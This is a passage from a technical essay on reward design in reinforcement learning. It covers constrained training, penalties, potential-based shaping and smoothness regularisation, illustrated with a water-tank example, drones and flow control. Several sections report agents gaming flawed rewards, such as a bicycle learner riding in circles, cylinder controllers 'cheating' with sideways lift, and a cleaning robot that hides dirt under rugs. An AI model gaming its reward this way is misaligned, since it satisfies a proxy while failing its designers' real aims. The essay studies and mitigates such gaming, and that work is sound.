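Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, later supplied a theory for this by proving that the proportional-integral update is equivalent to an older method, which adds a squared penalty on violations to the multiplier term. With a large enough proportional coefficient, the proportional-integral update can converge to solutions that plain updates miss. The equivalence holds when each multiplier update goes with a single gradient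 step, so it doesn't cover a learner that takes many steps between multiplier updates. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general rule that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and that includes the plain and PID updates as special cases.

### Three arguments against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a general case that deep learning should use constraints instead of fixed penalties wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. They start with the possibility that no weight gives the right answer. In their example, the learner chooses a number x between 0 and π/2:

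minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

When ε is 0.5, the best choice is π/6, the largest x the limit allows, because the cosine falls as x grows. The cosine there is 0.87. A fixed penalty would instead minimise cos(x) + c × sin(x). For any c of zero or more, this curve is shaped like an arch, so its lowest point is at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, its worst value. If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie. No value of c gives π/6 as the minimum, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier of 0.58.

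Constrained training also needs a carefully chosen multiplier update. Plain updates don't converge on this problem. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right x at the limits they tested, but only with a strongly damped proportional-integral update.

Their next argument is that weights are hard to tune. A weight sets the trade-off between the objective and the requirement, so the engineer learns what level it produces only by training. In one case, a search for the weight that would remove half of a neural network's parameters took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, both as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, but none of the weights did. Accuracy was 84 percent at the target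 and 74 percent with the closest weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, so the test is evidence that weights are harder to tune, not that no good weight exists.

The last argument for a limit is accountability. An inspector can check a limit such as "at most six hours a day", and raising it to eight is a visible decision. An engineer who lowers a penalty weight may relax the same requirement while appearing only to adjust a training setting. This is probably the most durable of the three arguments, since it would still hold if tuning methods improved.

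### Straight lines, dents and policies with memory

A fixed weight fails in the sine example and in the tank for different reasons. On a graph of the best attainable objective at each level of the requirement, a fixed weight selects the point where a straight line of a given slope first touches the curve. In the sine example, the curve has a dent that the line never reaches into. In the tank, the graph is straight, and how often there is water rises from never, with no pumping, to always, with the pump on half the time. A line of the same slope touches that whole stretch at once, and any other line touches only an end. A controller in the tank that can divide its time between two policies fills any dent with a straight line, but a fixed weight still can't pick out a point along it.

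Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a patrol task. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. A robot that chooses each move by flipping a fair coin solves the problem, spending a third of its time in each place.

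No weighted sum of rewards singles out that policy. Give each step at the base a reward of 1 and each step at a site that site's weight. If both weights are below 1, the robot gets the most reward by spending half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot gets the most reward by staying at that site forever. If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. The correct multipliers therefore give the right value but don't identify a policy that achieves it.

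As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose making the multiplier part of the state. During training, the controller learns the best policy for every value of λ. In operation, it keeps updating λ from its own record, and the policy changes as λ does. For the tank, λ tracks how far the pump has exceeded its allowance, and the controller learns to run the half-time cycle when λ is below 2 and to rest when it is above. If the controller updates λ once a day with K at 0.4, λ moves between 1.95 and 2.05 and the pump runs on alternate days, so the switching that spoiled the training run is now the solution.

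Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one, provided some policy meets them by some margin. The reward lost is at most proportional to the step size. The proof assumes the controller has learned the best policy for each multiplier, which a neural network will do only approximately. In a simulation that required patrolling four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the time, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

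Ordinary Lagrangian training also satisfies the limits on average if it is kept running, but the policy has to relearn its behaviour at each switch. In the three-place task, the multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds, and the policy switched about 8,000 rounds later.

### Shadow prices and exact penalties

The shadow price of a requirement is how much the objective would improve, per unit, if the requirement were loosened slightly. If the owner raises the pumping limit from 25 to 26 percent, the tank can hold water for another two percent of the time, so the shadow price is 2 rewards per step of pumping. This is why the multiplier hovered around 2. Above a limit of 50 percent, the shadow price is zero because more pumping adds no water. An owner can use the shadow price to decide whether a limit is worth keeping.

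It also shows how a penalty can reproduce a limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism penalties that apply only to the violation. For the tank, such a penalty gives the objective

share of time with water − κ × max(0, share of time pumping − 0.25)

The controller can pump up to a quarter of the time without penalty. Each pumping step beyond that adds 2 to the reward and subtracts a penalty κ, so for any κ above 2, whether 3 or 300, the best policy pumps 25 percent of the time. If every pumping step carried a penalty of 3 instead, the best policy would never pump.

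Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two approaches in building control, states the general rule that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions once the weight exceeds the shadow price. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) apply this result to the updates of a learning algorithm, but state it for weights at or above the shadow price. The weight should be strictly above it, because in the tank example a weight of exactly 2 makes every amount of pumping from a quarter to a half of the time equally good.

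The result depends on the shape of the penalty. If the tank's penalty were a weight κ times the square of the excess, the first bit of excess would add almost no penalty, and the best policy would pump for 0.25 + 1/κ of the time (for κ of 4 or more). A weight of 100 would give 26 percent, and no finite weight would bring pumping down to the 25 percent limit. *CSPO* (2026) says that smooth penalties usually match the constraint only as the weight goes to infinity, and warns that large weights can make training noisier and policies overcautious.

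If the trade-off curve is not convex, a penalty weight just above the shadow price may be too small. In the sine example with a limit of 0.5, suppose the penalty is a weight κ times the excess of sin(x) over 0.5. At π/2 the cosine is 0 and the excess is 0.5, so the total is 0.5κ. The total at the right answer is 0.87, so κ must exceed 1.73 to make π/2 worse, which is three times the shadow price of 0.58.

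A daily limit is also hard to enforce with a reward that depends only on the current step, because no single step of pumping exceeds a quarter of the day. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the running total of the constrained quantity to the state and apply penalties only once that total passes the limit. A tank controller would count its pumping minutes and face no penalty until the 361st of the day. With a heavy enough penalty, it would pump for 360 minutes and have water for up to 719 minutes every day, which many owners would prefer to having water on alternate days.

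Jiang and colleagues prove that a finite weight is enough to keep the expected cost within the limit, and that an infinite weight keeps every run within it. In practice, they start with a high weight and cut it by 5 percent whenever recent runs have all stayed within the limit, to keep the controller from becoming needlessly cautious.

### A floor under the reward

The limit can also be set on reward instead of control effort. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) minimized control effort while requiring a set level of reward. They reasoned that it is easier to say how well a robot should perform than to weigh its performance against its effort.

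The table compares simulated machines trained in three ways: with a reward floor of 0.9 out of 1, with no penalty on force, and with the benchmark's fixed bonus for low force. Each cell gives the average task reward, then the average control penalty.

| Task | Floor of 0.9 | No penalty | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 0.891 / 0.30 | 0.885 / 1.92 | 0.895 / 0.73 |
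| Humanoid, standing | 0.961 / 5.61 | 0.964 / 37.19 | 0.952 / 27.52 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.869 / 21.60 | 0.953 / 26.84 | 0.957 / 29.57 |

For standing, the floor cut the control penalty by about 80 percent relative to the benchmark's reward, without reducing performance. For walking, it cut the penalty by 27 percent, but the reward also fell by 9 percent. Bohez and colleagues expected this, because a humanoid can save effort by walking more slowly and the objective doesn't reward it for exceeding the floor. The average reward was slightly below 0.9 over the whole episode, which includes getting up to speed, but it was 0.903 in the second half.

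An engineer who wanted the faster walk would have needed a higher floor. Setting the floor at 0.9 is also a judgement about value, because it means treating reward as essential up to that level and worthless above it. The comparison uses only one default weighting, so it doesn't show that a floor beats the best fixed weight.

A second experiment used the Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, with forward speed as the reward and motor power as the main penalty. With speed uncapped, the heaviest of four penalty weights left the robot standing still, and the other three all produced a speed of about 1.25 metres per second. None of the four produced a speed in between, much as no size of penalty led to 25 percent pumping in the tank example.

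Bohez and colleagues then made the comparison fairer to the fixed-weight controllers by capping the reward at the target speed. Under this cap, the constrained controller did better mainly at the higher speeds. At a target of 0.5 metres per second, the best fixed weight overshot by 0.13 and used 251 watts, while the constrained controller overshot by 0.05 and used 143 watts. At 0.1 metres per second, one fixed weight came just as close to the target as the constrained controller and used less power, 104 watts against 127.

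Bohez and colleagues also gave each state its own multiplier, because a robot can meet an average speed by alternately lurching and stopping. With a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast during training. With state-dependent multipliers, it followed the target speed more closely. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, however, that a network of multipliers tends to make oscillation worse, because it can penalise safe states that resemble dangerous ones and can forget penalties that still apply. Bohez and colleagues made their comparison at only one target speed, so it can't settle the disagreement.

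### More than one number

The tank and the patrol task bear on the dispute over whether a single reward can express every goal. *Scalar reward is not enough*, the reply to Silver and colleagues, argues partly that weighted sums can't reach solutions where the trade-off curve bends inward. It adds that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities, such as "never flood the cellar, and only then save electricity".

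Silver and colleagues had argued that a single reward is the general case and that multiple objectives are a special case. The reply argues the opposite, since a list of rewards may contain just one. A learner with separate rewards for water and power can also learn policies for different trade-offs in advance, so an owner whose allowance changes from six hours to eight doesn't have to retrain it.

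These points are stronger objections to a fixed weighted sum of water and power than to a single reward in general. If the state includes the pumping so far that day, a single reward can express the daily limit by penalizing any excess. The owner still has to choose the limit, just as an owner who uses a price has to choose the price.

### Where limits go wrong

A limit may be impossible to meet. For example, no policy can provide water 90 percent of the time if the owner also limits pumping to 25 percent. *The Weakest Link* (2026) notes that no method can satisfy a budget below the lowest achievable cost. Under Lagrangian training, the multiplier then keeps growing, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful warning sign. Someone then has to decide which requirement to relax. In this situation, Chen and colleagues minimize the violation first and the cost second. A fixed price always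 produces some policy, but the engineer may not notice when that policy misses the requirement.

The standard limit also applies only on average. Suppose an installer tosses a coin for each new tank and permanently sets its pump either to the half-time cycle or to off. On average, the pumps run 25 percent of the time and the tanks have water half the time, so the policy meets the limit and performs as well as any other that does. But every tank with a running pump exceeds its six-hour allowance every day. Jiang and colleagues list stricter versions: a limit that no run may exceed, a cap on the probability of exceeding it, and a cap on the average excess. The designer has to choose among them, and the stricter ones usually reduce the reward.

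Even a strict limit applies only to the finished controller, which can violate it many times during Lagrangian training. These violations hardly matter in simulation, but they could matter a great deal if the controller is learning on a real pump. A controller that meets its limit in simulation may also fail to meet it in a real tank that drains faster. Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties have the same weakness.

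A limit can be stricter than the owner's interests justify. If the only drawback of pumping is electricity that costs the equivalent of 0.2 rewards per step, the half-time cycle is worth 0.9 per step to the owner. A 25 percent limit reduces that to about 0.45, because it forbids pumping steps that would each earn 2 and cost 0.2. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. An electricity bill usually has no such threshold, though a contract that cuts off the supply after six hours would set one.

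## The case for additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Penalties and limits on actions both work by changing which policy is best. The more cautious theorists see this as dangerous. If a term meant only to guide learning also changes the best policy, the controller learns to solve a different problem, so these theorists ask for a proof that the term leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

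Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the learner received extra reward for riding towards the goal and was not penalised for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

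*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper that dealt with this problem, illustrates it with a few places in a row and a goal at the end. Each step loses 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever is then worth more than reaching the goal. The fix is to take the bonus back by subtracting 3 for each step away from the goal, on top of the usual 1. The pair of steps then loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

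### Differences of potential

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a theorem in 1999. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to every reward the term

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof that such a term is harmless. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of the added terms over T steps is

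[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so all but the first and last cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The controller doesn't choose that state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

The whole ranking therefore survives, and Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

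For the tank, an engineer might set the potential to 1 at levels 1 and 2 and to 0 at levels 0 and 3. With γ at 0.9, pumping at level 2 adds −1 to the immediate reward, while resting there adds −0.1. Switching off at level 3 adds +0.9. These additions would help a learner that keeps pumping at the high levels only because its training stopped short of the optimum.

The proof assumes that the process never ends or that the potential is zero wherever it ends. Suppose each training run starts at level 2 and stops after ten steps, but the code doesn't set the final potential to zero. The half-time cycle finishes at level 2 and keeps a bonus of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, while always-on finishes at level 3 and keeps nothing. Here the bug favours the policy an engineer might want, but if the potential were the water level, it would favour the flood by 0.35.

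### What the necessity result adds

The 1999 paper also proved a converse. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that uses the theorem, states the converse precisely. If an added term does not have the potential form, then for some choice of dynamics and reward, no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it. An engineer who knows only the states and actions must therefore use a term of the potential form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

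Engineers usually know more than that, for example that a tank's level can't jump from 0 to 3. Jenner and colleagues prove that knowing which moves are impossible doesn't add to the list of safe additions, provided that whenever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. The tank without the random leak meets this condition, since turning the pump on always leads to a different level than leaving it off. So even an engineer who knew every impossible move could not count on a pump penalty to leave the best policy unchanged for every reward the owner might choose.

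However, the necessity result shows only that a penalty on pumping must do harm under some reward, which may not be the one the owner has in mind.

### Why a safe term cannot stop the pump

Potential-based terms can't break the tie between always-on and half-time pumping. With the potential above and a start at level 2, always-on loses 1 on its way up to level 3 and nothing after that. The half-time cycle loses 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Both returns therefore fall from 10 to 9. A chart of the undiscounted average would be misleading because it would show always-on at 1 per step and the half-time cycle at 0.9. In the tank with the random leak, always-on stays strictly best, by the same margin as before.

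No choice of potential can demote a degenerate optimum, because that requires changing the ranking of policies, which a potential-based term never does. A plain bonus of 0.1 for each rise in the water level would break the tie, since the half-time cycle would earn 1.05 per step and the always-on policy would earn 1. Subtracting 0.1 for each fall would restore the tie.

Some researchers have tried to convert arbitrary rewards into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a conversion in 2015 that uses potentials depending on the state, action and time. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can alter the best policy, and proposed instead to shrink the added reward to zero during training.

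For the tank, a fading pump penalty is a compromise. A learner that has settled on the half-time cycle by the time the penalty disappears has no incentive to leave it or to stay. With the random leak, always-on becomes the best policy again once the penalty is gone, and a learner that keeps training should eventually find it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) treats how the speed of such changes relates to the learner's stability as an open question.

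The tie also shows that "leaving the best policy unchanged" can mean two things. Jenner and colleagues require the whole set of optimal policies to stay the same. A weaker standard requires only that every policy that is optimal with the term was already optimal without it. In the tank without the random leak, a small on-time penalty removes the always-on policy from the optimal set, so it fails the strict standard but meets the weaker one. The weaker standard should be enough for an owner who fears only a loss of water.

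### How large a penalty can be without changing anything

In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) work out how much a penalty that isn't potential-based can disturb the original task. Their penalty measures how far outcomes are from those a designer prefers, but the results hold for any fixed penalty function with values between 0 and a maximum C, multiplied by a weight λ. This includes an on-time penalty, for which C is 1. The mathematics is standard, as they acknowledge.

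The most that penalties can ever take from a return is λC/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of paying the maximum at every step. Let Δ be the smallest lead, over all states, of the best action over the next best. If

λC/(1 − γ) < Δ

then the best action remains best in every state. Adding the penalty lowers the value of each action by something between zero and the left-hand side, so an action that leads by more than that can't be overtaken.

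In the tank with the random leak and γ at 0.9, the advantage of always-on is smallest at level 3, where leaving the pump on is worth 0.108 more than switching it off. An on-time penalty below 0.0108 is therefore certain to leave the flood in place, which is the opposite of what the owner wants. The penalty that stops the flood is about 0.11, as before, which is ten times higher because resting for one step saves only one step's penalty. Keeping the penalty below the bound is sufficient but not necessary to leave the best policy unchanged, and the bound can be very conservative when γ is near 1.

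If the penalty does change the best policy, the new policy's return under the original reward is lower by at most the penalties it avoids, since otherwise the old policy would still be better. This loss is never more than λC/(1 − γ), which is 2 when λ is 0.2, compared with a return of about 9.9 from a full tank. At that λ, the best policy switches off at level 3, which avoids 0.89 in penalties and lowers the original return by 0.48.

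When actions tie, Δ is zero and no positive weight satisfies the condition. Wu and colleagues give the example of two actions that both earn 1 and differ only in their penalties. Any positive weight makes one of them strictly worse, and a tie-breaking pump penalty relies on this effect. The penalty sacrifices little return, since by the same bound a weight of 0.001 in the tank can reduce it by at most 0.01.

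A penalty without the potential form may even help the learner. Wu and colleagues trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After two million steps, agents with a lightly weighted penalty succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for agents without it. These figures are averages of only three training runs, and part of the penalty was a constant charge per step, which by itself encourages finishing early, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the designer's preferences.

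### Acting on the policy and leaving the reward alone

A related proposal doesn't touch the reward at all. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, set out to cure controllers that switch rapidly back and forth. They argue that a reward term teaches smoothness only indirectly, because the learner first has to estimate how its actions affect future reward. Smoothness is a property of the policy, so it can enter the policy's training directly. Their method, CAPS, maximises

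J − λ_T × |π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})| − λ_S × |π(s_t) − π(s̄)|

where J is the usual training objective and π(s) is the action in state s. The temporal term penalises a change of action from one step to the next. The spatial term compares the action in the current state with the action in a randomly perturbed copy s̄, so that sensor noise has less effect.

Adding the two smoothness terms to the training objective does not preserve the optimal policy in the theorem's sense. The reward is unchanged, but training now trades it against smoothness. If the best controller switches between extreme actions, as it often does when the reward doesn't penalize effort, the smoothness terms pull the policy away from it.

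Mysore and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor drone. They compared it with a hand-tuned PID controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose reward contained elaborate smoothness terms.

| Controller, in real flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | High-frequency content of motor signal (× 10³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
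| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79 percent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79 percent higher. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight. The CAPS controllers also trained on a much simpler reward, so the smoothness terms may not account for all of the saving.

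When the reward included only tracking error, the simulated controllers used less than 20 percent of peak motor power, but a real drone needs roughly 30 percent to stay in the air. Mysore and colleagues had to put a minimum-thrust term back into the reward, because smoothness doesn't determine how hard the motors should run.

### Smoother methods and what they cost

Later work has tried to make control smoother while losing less performance. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, returned to adding penalties to the reward. They penalised either the change in the action, the change in that change, or the third difference, called jerk. On a simulated running robot, the jerk penalty cut the variability of jerk by 79 percent, but the task reward fell from 1,052 to 725. On a lunar-landing task, the average reward rose from 204 to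 230. In a simulated two-zone building, the heating and ventilation equipment switched 60 percent less often.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that penalising jerk works best. They gave all three penalties the same weight to make the comparison fair, but the jerk penalty was still effectively much heavier. For example, a signal that flips between −1 and +1 at every step has a squared first difference of 4 and a squared third difference of 64. The heavier penalty may explain part of both the smoother motion and the lost reward.

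Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, smooth the policy itself, mainly in the states where actions vary most. On a real four-legged robot, their controller tracked speed commands about as well as an unsmoothed one by the end of training, and the robot's joints did less mechanical work. When the commands changed abruptly, the robot fell with the unsmoothed controller but kept walking with theirs. But on a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for speed, stronger smoothing steadily lowered the return.

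The best measured trade-off comes from Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They keep only the temporal term of CAPS and increase its weight linearly from zero during training, so that the learner finds rewarding behaviour before it has to smooth it. They also prove why the spatial term may be unnecessary. If two states can lead to the same next state, the temporal term pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other.

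Across five tasks and two learning algorithms, high-frequency content fell by 63 percent on average without a loss of return. Raising the weight gradually mattered most on the simulated four-legged robot with one of the algorithms, where using the full weight from the start cut the return from 3,656 to 2,572, while the rising weight gave 4,251. On the same task, the method in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), which compares each action with a prediction made one step earlier, lowered the smoothness score from 2.29 to 1.38, compared with 0.56 for the new method. The comparison was not entirely even, because Ahn and colleagues tuned their own weight to be as smooth as possible without losing return, but ran most of the rival methods with settings from earlier work.

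Another test used a real robot arm, which had to hold its hand within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. The unsmoothed controller succeeded on 8 percent of attempts, CAPS on 50 percent and the new method on 72 percent. Smoothing improved performance on the task itself, because without it the arm shook too much to stay near the target.

### Smooth and always on

None of these methods would stop the flood. An always-on controller chooses the same action at every step and in every state, so both terms of CAPS are zero, and so is its jerk. A heating system that never turns off also has the fewest possible switching events.

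Smoothing makes the problem worse for a pump with only two settings. The half-time cycle switches the pump on or off at every step, so in the tank without the random leak, any positive weight on the temporal term breaks the tie in favour of always-on. A heavy start penalty had the same effect.

A variable-speed pump could run steadily at half speed, which is just as smooth as full speed and spills nothing. But the two speeds would score the same on both smoothness and water, and the tank's reward has no term that rules out running at full speed. The drone doesn't have this problem because its tracking reward rules out fixing the motors at full power, which would leave it unable to follow its pilot's commands.

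## The case for penalising the unwanted result instead of the action

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, see a useless policy as a sign that the reward leaves something out. They would identify the unwanted result that the reward ignores and penalise it directly. They consider penalising actuator use a poor substitute, because the controller needs the actuator to do its job.

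### Less drag, more lift

In *Artificial Neural Networks trained through Deep Reinforcement Learning discover control strategies*, Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues (2018) trained a controller to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a flowing fluid. Fluid flowing past a cylinder forms vortices that break away from alternate sides. The low pressure behind the cylinder pulls it downstream (drag), and the alternating vortices push it from side to side (lift). The controller operates a jet on each side of the cylinder. When one jet blows, the other sucks in the same amount, and neither may move more than 6 percent of the flow that the cylinder intercepts. Both jets point across the stream, so they can't propel the cylinder forwards and can reduce drag only by changing how the wake forms.

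The reward is

r = −(average drag) − 0.2 × |average lift|

where both forces are standard coefficients, averaged over one cycle of vortex shedding. With this reward, the controller cut drag by about 8 percent. Without the lift term it cut drag by up to about 18 percent, but produced a sideways force that would be harmful in most practical uses. Rabault and colleagues call this cheating.

In Rabault and Kuhnle (2019), *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategies of Flow Control Through a Multi-Environment Approach*, the jets blew constantly in one direction at full strength after a certain point in the run. The wake became lopsided, and fluid ran faster past the top of the cylinder than past the bottom. Faster flow goes with lower pressure, so a steady force pulled the cylinder upwards. The run they illustrate exaggerates the effect, because Rabault and Kuhnle allowed stronger jets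 than usual to make the bias easier to see.

The lift penalty works partly because it uses average lift. When vortices leave both sides evenly, the lift cancels over a full cycle, so the natural swings add nothing to the penalty. A steady push doesn't cancel, so the penalty falls almost entirely on one-sided blowing. The penalty still needs enough weight to deter it. The uncontrolled drag coefficient is about 3.2, so going from an 8 to an 18 percent reduction lowers it by about another 0.32. At a weight of 0.2, the average lift coefficient has to exceed 1.6 before the penalty outweighs that gain, but the lift coefficient in an uncontrolled flow peaks at about 1. Rabault and Kuhnle weighted lift equally with drag, which lowers the threshold to 0.32. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) also uses a weight of 1, and *Dynamic Feature-based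 Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flow Control of Circular Cylinder* (2023) keeps the lift term only to rule out impractical strategies.

The controller trained with the lift term also used its jets sparingly, although the reward did not penalise their use. Once it had calmed the wake, the jet flow was only about 0.5 percent of the intercepted flow, a twelfth of the limit.

### Would a charge for the jets have worked?

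The answer rests partly on reasoning, because the nearest experiment used a different body. A penalty on jet strength reduces the reward for constant full-strength blowing. But the reward doesn't include sideways force, so the controller would keep any one-sided blowing whose drag reduction outweighed the penalty. A light penalty might therefore leave the wake lopsided, and a heavy one might also suppress the pulses that calm the vortices. An intermediate weight could well give a good controller, since keeping the wake lopsided takes constant effort, while keeping it calm takes very little.

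*Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of reward on a square body with jets near its rear edges. One reward was the power saved through lower drag minus the power the jets used. It has no weight to tune, because both terms are in units of power. The other combined drag and lift, with the same weight of 0.2 as on the cylinder. Controllers trained with either reward removed nearly all the drag that vortex shedding causes.

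Judged by drag alone, then, penalising jet power worked about as well as penalising lift. Xia and colleagues did not train a controller with both penalties removed, so it is unclear whether one-sided blowing was ever advantageous on the square body. In their formula, jet power grows with the cube of jet speed. Running both jets at full strength uses power equivalent to 28 percent of the uncontrolled drag, but running them at half strength uses only about 3.5 percent. The penalty therefore strongly discourages extreme blowing but does little to discourage a moderate bias.

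Penalising the action can also reduce wasted effort, as it did for the jets that Chatzimanolakis and colleagues tested, but that is a separate aim from keeping the cylinder free of sideways force. A designer who cares about both aims needs to penalise both the action and the sideways force.

### Penalising the spill

For the tank, the missing item is spilled water, and each step with a spill again incurs a penalty of c. Without the random leak, any positive c breaks the tie between always-on and the half-time cycle.

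With the random leak, the always-on tank starts 80 percent of its steps full and spills in each of them, so it earns 0.989 − 0.801c. The controller that switches off only at level 3 never spills and still earns 0.945. It becomes the best rule once c exceeds about 0.055 and remains so however large c gets. The on-time penalty had to lie between about 0.11 and 1.58, and above that range the pump never ran.

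A spill penalty amounts to a penalty on pumping that applies only at level 3, where pumping does harm. An engineer can greatly overestimate the damage from a flood without making the controller worse, because a sensible controller never spills. If some spills were unavoidable, for example because a sudden inflow could overfill even a carefully run tank, a very heavy penalty might make the controller keep the tank nearly empty.

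Those who favour penalising the action can fairly reply that the spill penalty doesn't account for electricity or wear. If the owner pays for those, pumping is itself an unwanted result, and both views support penalising it.

### When the named result comes back

Jia and Xu (2026), in *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that penalising lift does not always stop a controller from reducing drag while increasing lift. They tested jets at five positions on a cylinder at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 400, with a reward that penalised both drag and lift. In one case at a Reynolds number of 400, the controller drove the jets to their limits. Drag fell but lift rose to its maximum, and the training reward still converged smoothly.

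A different fault appeared at a Reynolds number of 300, with the jets in a less favourable position. Drag fell by 31 percent, slightly more than the 28 percent that better-placed jets achieved. The lift averaged zero but fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.94, compared with less than 0.1 for the better-placed jets.

Jia and Xu responded by penalising unsteady forces directly, in a new reward that also subtracts the standard deviations of drag and lift over a shedding cycle. With this change alone, the forces stayed unsteady and the jets made rapid, jerky corrections. The flow settled only when the controller also received a recent history of its sensor readings instead of a single snapshot. With both changes, controllers steadied the flow at all five jet positions and cut drag by 8 to 34 percent, depending mainly on the Reynolds number.

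Jia and Xu did not test the old reward with the sensor history, so the history may explain much of the improvement. Xia and colleagues kept their power-based reward fixed and added a history of readings and actions to a controller that had sensors only on the body's rear surface. Its drag reduction rose from 56 to 97 percent of the possible amount. Some behaviour that seems to result from a faulty reward may therefore result from the controller having too little information about the wake.

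Jia and Xu also recommend constraints against extreme jet settings. This is a small concession to those who prefer limits, since every study here already caps jet strength.

### The robot that hid the dirt

In the cylinder example, lift is only one of several things a designer might care about. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, uses a simulated world small enough for the penalty to cover everything the reward leaves out. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry one patch at a time to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

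The robot can cheat by covering dirt, or by picking it up and holding it until the episode ends. Osei's cost signal adds 1 each time the robot covers dirt and 1 if it is still holding dirt at the last step. Over a whole episode,

rise in proxy = true reward + cost

The proof works by counting patches. Each patch that no longer looks dirty adds 1 to the proxy, whether it is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip. A patch in the bin also adds 1 to the true reward, while one under a rug or in the robot's grip adds 1 to the cost. Patches left on the floor add nothing. The robot can hold only one patch, so the check at the last step doesn't miss any.

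Osei trained the penalised robot on the rise in the proxy minus λ times the cost, with λ fixed at 2 where Lagrangian training would adjust it. A potential-based shaping term guided both robots towards the dirt and the bin. Leaving that term and discounting aside, the identity turns the total into

true reward − (λ − 1) × cost

With λ at 1 this equals the true reward, and with λ at 2 every act of cheating also loses a point. Osei stresses that the learner never receives the true reward. But in this grid, a designer who can detect both kinds of cheating can work out by subtraction how much dirt reached the bin.

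| Final policy | Sensor count (maximum 24) | Times it covered dirt | Deliveries (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward only | 23 | 2 | 0 |
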